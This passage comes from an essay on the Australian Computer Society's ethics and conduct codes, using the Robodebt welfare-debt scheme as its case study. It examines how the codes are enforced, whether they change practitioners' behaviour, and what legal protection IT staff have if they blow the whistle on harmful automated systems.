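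Both inquiries came after McDonald's article and weaken its case. Officials who kept the legal advice from Cabinet and the Ombudsman are unlikely to have shown it to a programmer. The anti-corruption commission also concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme unless Parliament changed the law.

The Royal Commission found that people at DHS took the lawfulness of averaging so much for granted that neither junior nor senior lawyers there could challenge it as their professional duties required. Those duties are binding, and lawyers who breach them can lose the right to practise, so the code of a voluntary society would probably have had less influence on programmers.

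Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern the professional duties of government lawyers, but none concerns those of IT staff. The Commission also recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff about new programs, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* says the Commission's report also called for both the organisations and the individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI systems to be held accountable.

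### What the builders knew and could have done

The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses, according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, yet Clarke and colleagues were struck by the "near-invisibility" of information systems professionals in the evidence. They thought public servants with little IT background might have designed the whole process and perhaps written some of the code. Executives might have thought little of their IT staff, or excluded them because they expected unwelcome advice.

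If so, McDonald's "cluster" hardly existed, but this too is conjecture. Clarke and colleagues worked from published material because DHS would not open its records, and the Royal Commission complained that the department documented its processes haphazardly. Centrelink and its predecessors had run one of the country's largest computing operations since the 1960s, so it is hard to believe that no IT professional worked on the system. Nobody has established publicly who those people were, whether any belonged to the ACS, or whether any of them objected.

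What they could have known depends on the date. Before the launch, anyone who read the specification could see that it treated irregular pay as steady, and DHS had acknowledged in its own operational guidance that there were difficulties with averaging when a person had worked for only part of the year. From December 2016 the press reported many complaints. In April 2017, however, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with legislative and policy requirements. A worried programmer who did not know that an official had misled the Ombudsman could reasonably have been less worried in May than in January.

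A technical employee could have helped most by testing the averaging rule on old cases. DHS staff had investigated thousands of discrepancies by hand, and Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that only about a quarter of those clients owed money. Running the rule on the closed files would have shown how often it produced a debt where staff had found none. The test needed no legal training, and a member could have given the result to a manager under the Conduct Code's duty to warn stakeholders about a project. It is unclear whether anyone tried such a test. Clarke and colleagues could not even determine whether DHS had studied how difficult its demands would be for recipients to meet.

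According to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, evidence to the Royal Commission suggests that many people recognised the scheme's flaws but did not challenge its output, so even a good test might have changed nothing. Wigan (2020), in *Rethinking IT Professional Ethics*, offers one explanation. Wigan re-examined a survey of IT professionals from the ACS's 1999 ethics task force and saw in it a philosophy of risk avoidance that protected organisations and restricted individuals. The chain from an algorithm's author to its final use had also grown too long for the author's values to have much effect on that use, and the managers at the point of use did not have to sign up to any professional code.

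The criticism only partly fits the Conduct Code, which ranks the public above the employer and so does not simply protect organisations. But its duties all fall on individuals, and nothing in it could have obliged DHS to listen. Wigan still held that IT staff had a responsibility to raise concerns early, because they could foresee the results of a design better than most. Wigan also wanted professional societies to help resolve such concerns before anyone had to become a public whistleblower.

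On current evidence, the officials who concealed the legal problem bear far more responsibility than the people who wrote the software. McDonald was right that those who understood the arithmetic had a duty to speak up, but had no basis for concluding that they had failed to do so.

### Simple arithmetic and learned models

Robodebt contained no machine learning, and some people doubt it offers many lessons about AI. The Royal Commission described a "system of business rules" that was extremely rigid and changed only when people changed it. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology-law centre, argued in a submission that the scheme was an example of poorly designed automation, not of the dangers of automation itself.

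The distinction matters little for the codes, since their clauses cover both kinds of system. Robodebt's basic mistake, treating an estimate as a fact about a person, is also easy to repeat with a learned model. Suppose DHS had trained a model to estimate fortnightly earnings from a person's occupation, age and annual income. The model might have been right much more often than a simple average. But the law required actual earnings, so a debt based only on the model's estimate would probably have been unlawful too. The department could have used the model to choose which cases to investigate, then used payslips to calculate any debt.

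The effect of scale also applies to AI work. Wigan wrote that in 20% of Robodebt cases there was no debt. At that rate, sending 20,000 notices a year would produce 4,000 false accusations, and sending 20,000 a week for a year would produce more than 200,000. A model that is more accurate than a careless clerk can therefore still do more harm if an agency uses it on enough people.

McDonald's question about competence does not apply as well to learned models. Anyone could find Robodebt's fault with simple arithmetic, but a competent engineer can build a learned model without noticing that it fails for, say, seasonal workers. Engineers who say they had no idea are then more often telling the truth. This makes the duty to test more demanding, because testing may be the only way to find the fault.

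Publishing the method would also achieve less for a learned model than for Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent scrutiny. Robodebt's rule fits into one sentence, and an outside accountant could have refuted it in an afternoon. The accountant could learn very little from the millions of numbers inside a learned model, so an agency would also have to publish test results, broken down by the kinds of people the model will be used to assess. Robodebt made the same error every year, but a learned model's errors can change after retraining or when the labour market shifts, so the agency would have to repeat the tests.

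The Royal Commission expected that more complex systems could cause worse disasters, because of their speed and scale and because their errors would be harder to trace. Clarke, Michael and Abbas argued in *Robodebt* (2023), an earlier version of their study, that organisations should not act on opaque inferences without first testing them carefully against reality. They also doubted whether any automated decision was acceptable if it could seriously harm people who had no explanation and no recourse. An agency with a highly accurate model could still make such decisions if the few people it wrongly accused could not find out why.

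## How the codes are enforced and whom they reach

The ACS's disciplinary procedure starts with a complaint against a particular member, so the ACS could not have disciplined the "cluster" of Robodebt staff whom McDonald accused in *IT professionals are to blame for robodebt*, published in Information Age.

### How a complaint proceeds

Anyone can complain about a member, including people outside the society. According to ACS, the complainant must fill in every section of a Complaint Summary Form and enclose supporting evidence. Complaints with a case to answer, which ACS calls "substantiated", go to the society's Disciplinary Committee.

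Section 5 of the Australian Computer Society's *National Regulations* (2023) requires the complainant, the accused member and a Disciplinary Hearing Panel to first try to resolve the complaint without a hearing. They can use mediation or another method, as long as the panel thinks it appropriate and both sides agree to it.

The panel must give at least 21 days' notice of a hearing. The complainant must send the accused any documents at least a week before the hearing, and needs the chair's permission to rely on evidence that was not in the original complaint.

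At the hearing, the complainant presents the case, and the accused may cross-examine the complainant and any witnesses. If the panel decides that this evidence is not enough to substantiate the complaint, it must dismiss the complaint without calling for a defence. Otherwise, the accused may give an explanation and call witnesses. The complainant may cross-examine those witnesses but needs permission to cross-examine the accused. The panel then decides whether the complaint is proved and what disciplinary action to take, if any.

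The panel's power to impose sanctions comes from rule 7.1.2 of the society's separate Rules. Because the ACS does not control who may work in computing, its heaviest penalty is loss of membership.

ACS allows appeals in some circumstances. An Appeal Panel reviews the first panel's decision and its conduct of the hearing. The Appeal Panel may hold its own hearing, but not to rehear the complaint. ACS pays for the panels and generally reimburses the reasonable out-of-pocket expenses of a complainant who succeeds or a member whose case the panel dismisses.

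This procedure protects the accused fairly well, but it leaves the complainant to prove the case, and section 5 gives the panel no power to obtain documents from an employer. Suppose a woman suspects that an engineer released a hiring model after it had failed a test for sex bias. She would need the test results before she filled in the complaint form, but they are on the firm's computers. A colleague of the engineer could make a much stronger complaint, but might lose their job over it.

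### The public record

There appears to be no public record of the ACS upholding a complaint against a member or expelling one, over Robodebt, AI work or anything else. This is weak evidence that it has never done so, because only the panel, the parties, their representatives, witnesses and a few advisers and staff may attend a hearing, and section 5 does not require the society to publish the result.

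Other professional bodies disclose more than the ACS. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the ACM's council voted unanimously in June 2021 to revoke a computer engineering professor's membership for repeated breaches of its code. The ACM named the professor. CPA Australia, an accountants' body, has published the outcome of a hearing in which its tribunal ended a person's membership, but withheld the name. AusIMM, the Australian mining professionals' body, publishes the number of complaints it receives each year. It received four in 2023, half as many as in 2022 (AusIMM 2023). Even a count like this from the ACS would show whether anyone uses its procedure, and it would not identify anybody.

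Some of the officials behind Robodebt faced discipline under the public service's own code of conduct. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* reports that 12 people breached that code 97 times. Only four of them still worked for the public service, and their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The Commission says those who had resigned or retired were not sanctioned. An employer can reduce someone's pay or rank, which the ACS cannot, but it loses that power when the person leaves.

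### Merkel and Burmeister on the code's "teeth"

Robert Merkel, a lecturer in software engineering at Monash University, and Burmeister debated these limits in October 2015, soon after Volkswagen blamed its emissions scandal on unlawful conduct by engineers and technicians. Merkel argued that the ACS code had a "total lack of teeth" and no realistic prospect of gaining any.

Merkel pointed out that IT professionals "do not get paid by the public interest". Businesses pay them, and at least some businesses will do harmful things for profit. Engineers, accountants and lawyers face the same pressure, but Merkel thought their position was different because bodies with legal backing control entry to their professions. Most IT jobs in Australia have no such body controlling entry, and advertisements for them list experience in particular technologies much more often than credentials.

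Merkel did not expect the ACS to become a gatekeeper, because IT work is highly specialised and its specialties change faster than institutions can keep up. Some people might make personal sacrifices to refuse harmful work, but a business with enough money would find someone else to do it, somewhere in the world. Merkel saw the code as an educational tool at best, and students cared more about whichever technology employers wanted.

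Burmeister, by then chair of the society's ethics committee, conceded much of this. The legal and medical professions can end careers by expelling members, but a young profession that cannot make membership compulsory has to rely on the "carrot". Burmeister thought this approach was working, as members were taking ethics subjects, often at their own expense, and keeping up the yearly training needed for certification. The society was also developing an online ethics test, modelled on a Canadian one, which it hoped to add to the annual requirements for certified members.

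Burmeister's figures came from two surveys on professional ethics. The 2006 survey drew 351 responses in six months, a rate of 1.9%, and the 2013 survey drew 2,315 in two months, a rate of 12.4%. The rates imply that each survey went to about 18,500 people. The increase shows only that more people were willing to answer questions about ethics, and better publicity could also have caused it. The members who pay for an ethics course are also probably not the ones who most need it.

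Merkel was right about punishment but underestimated what an engineer can achieve by refusing. A firm can replace an engineer who will not release a biased model, but that takes time, and her replacement will have the same test results. If she has put the problem in writing, her manager cannot claim ignorance of it.

Burmeister later gave more weight to pressure from employers, a position close to Merkel's original one. In *Professional ethics in the information age*, Burmeister (2017) wrote that there had been little recognition of how the "corporatisation" of ICT professionals affected their ability to act ethically, and called for research on encouraging ethical behaviour in corporate workplaces.

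### Certification, courts and universities

The most valuable incentive the Australian Computer Society offers is a limit on how much a client can recover from a certified member in court. According to the society's *The ACS Professional Standards scheme*, this limit has existed since 2010. It covers members with the society's Certified Professional designation unless they have an exemption. The Professional Standards Councils (2025), the statutory bodies that approve such schemes, regulate the associations that run them. Those associations must regulate their members effectively and keep improving their standards.

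The Australian Computer Society (2025) prepared the current scheme to run for five years from January 2025. It caps liability at $2 million for each cause of action. If a certified consultant's faulty model cost a bank $5 million and the bank won in court, it could recover only $2 million from the consultant, provided the consultant had suitable insurance for at least that amount. The society says the scheme is not intended to cover losses from death, personal injury, fraud or dishonesty.

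In return, certified members must follow both codes, do at least 30 hours of professional development a year and complete an annual declaration. The society audits a random sample of those in the scheme. An auditor can check an insurance policy or a training record fairly easily, but would struggle to find out whether a member had kept quiet about a failed test, so the system depends largely on members being honest about their own ethical conduct.

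The scheme makes expulsion more serious for some people. A consultant who lost membership would lose the cap on liability for future work, and perhaps some clients. But certified members can be exempt from the scheme if they do only internal work and earn all their professional income from an employer that does not sell technology services. A data scientist who builds models for a bank's own use could qualify, as could a programmer in a welfare department. They would still have to follow the codes, but they would lose much less if expelled.

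The codes can also matter in court. In the Conduct Code's preamble, ACS warns about negligence claims and adds that an expert witness may quote the code when assessing someone's conduct. The code is not law, so a person who sues still has to show that the engineer owed them a duty, fell below a reasonable standard and caused their loss. The code is evidence of that standard. In principle, an expert could cite it even against an engineer who never joined ACS, because the court would ask what a competent practitioner would have done.

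The Ethics Code is less suited to this use because it contains no similar statement and the society describes it in the preamble as going beyond legal requirements. A defendant could therefore argue that it sets an ideal rather than a minimum. The society reports no substantial history of clients suing technology professionals for negligence, although it thinks this is changing in areas such as cyber security.

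The ACS also accredits university computing courses, which gives it some influence over people who will never join. Accreditation can ensure that a degree covers professional ethics, but not that students take the subject seriously, which was Merkel's complaint. It also does not bind students after they graduate.

### Whether codes change behaviour

If punishment is rare and reaches few people, the codes have to work mainly by influencing members' decisions. The best-known test of whether a code does this is a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* They gave short written dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, asked some of them to consider the ACM's code, and compared their answers with a control group's. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial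 Intelligence* (2022) reports that they found "no evidence" that the code influenced the decisions, and cites several other studies in support of the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

The experiment is now eight years old, and its result applies only partly to the ACS. It tested the effect of having a different code in mind while answering questions on paper. ACS members, by contrast, have agreed to follow their codes and can in theory be disciplined under them. A sample of 168 people could also miss a small effect.

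An engineer may know that she should report a biased model and still need something to show her manager. A code could help her act on a decision she has already made, but an experiment that tests whether people choose the right answer would not detect that effect. The code could also fail to help her, and there seems to be no study of ACS members that settles the question.

Other evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. The British Computer Society's undated article *Have IT ethics become if then else statements* cites a study of university alumni which suggested that codes had some benefit for people without firm ethical foundations of their own. But it also cites studies in Australia and Britain, including a 2010 survey, which suggested that younger IT professionals were less ethically aware than older ones despite more teaching of computer ethics. The article concludes that there is little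 evidence that codes succeed.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) proposes that software engineers deliberate about the ethics of a system as they build it, because a code alone gives them too little help. The cases in the ACS's optional education program are a modest step towards this. The paper also argues that some questions, such as whether a company should develop a product at all, belong to business ethics and not to the development team. This division is sensible, but it leaves a gap if the people who run the business have no code to follow.

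### Support for members who speak up

The Conduct Code offers members help with ethical dilemmas in general, but it offers support for whistleblowing only about the behaviour of other members. An engineer whose manager is not a member could ask for advice, but the code does not promise to support her if she reports him.

It is unclear how much help the society now provides in practice. ACS gives one email address for questions about the Ethics Code and another for complaints, but its ethics page does not mention a confidential advice service. The ACS education program covers speaking up about unprofessional conduct, which may prepare members for a difficult conversation but does not give them someone to consult beforehand.

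Legal protection has to come from elsewhere, mainly the Corporations Act in the private sector. The Act protects employees and contractors who report misconduct or an "improper state of affairs" to certain recipients, including the company's directors, senior managers and auditors, and the corporate regulator. They are protected when they go to a journalist only if they have already reported the matter to a regulator and, except in an emergency, waited at least 90 days. An engineer might also have trouble showing that a model which performs badly for some groups, but may be lawful, is an "improper state of affairs".

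The Public Interest Disclosure Act covers federal public servants and the staff of many contractors. They are generally expected to report within government first, and the Act does not protect mere disagreement with government policy. It would probably have protected a programmer who told a supervisor at DHS that income averaging was unlawful, but not one who objected only that the scheme was too harsh.

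Neither law lists the ACS among the bodies that can receive a protected disclosure. This is a problem for a member who wants to complain about a colleague, because the society's form requires evidence, and the best evidence may be the employer's confidential test results. If she encloses them, she could breach her contract, and the colleague could accuse her of breaching the Ethics Code's clause on proprietary information. She would be safer seeing a lawyer before she fills in the form. The Corporations Act protects what she tells a lawyer to get advice about its whistleblower provisions.
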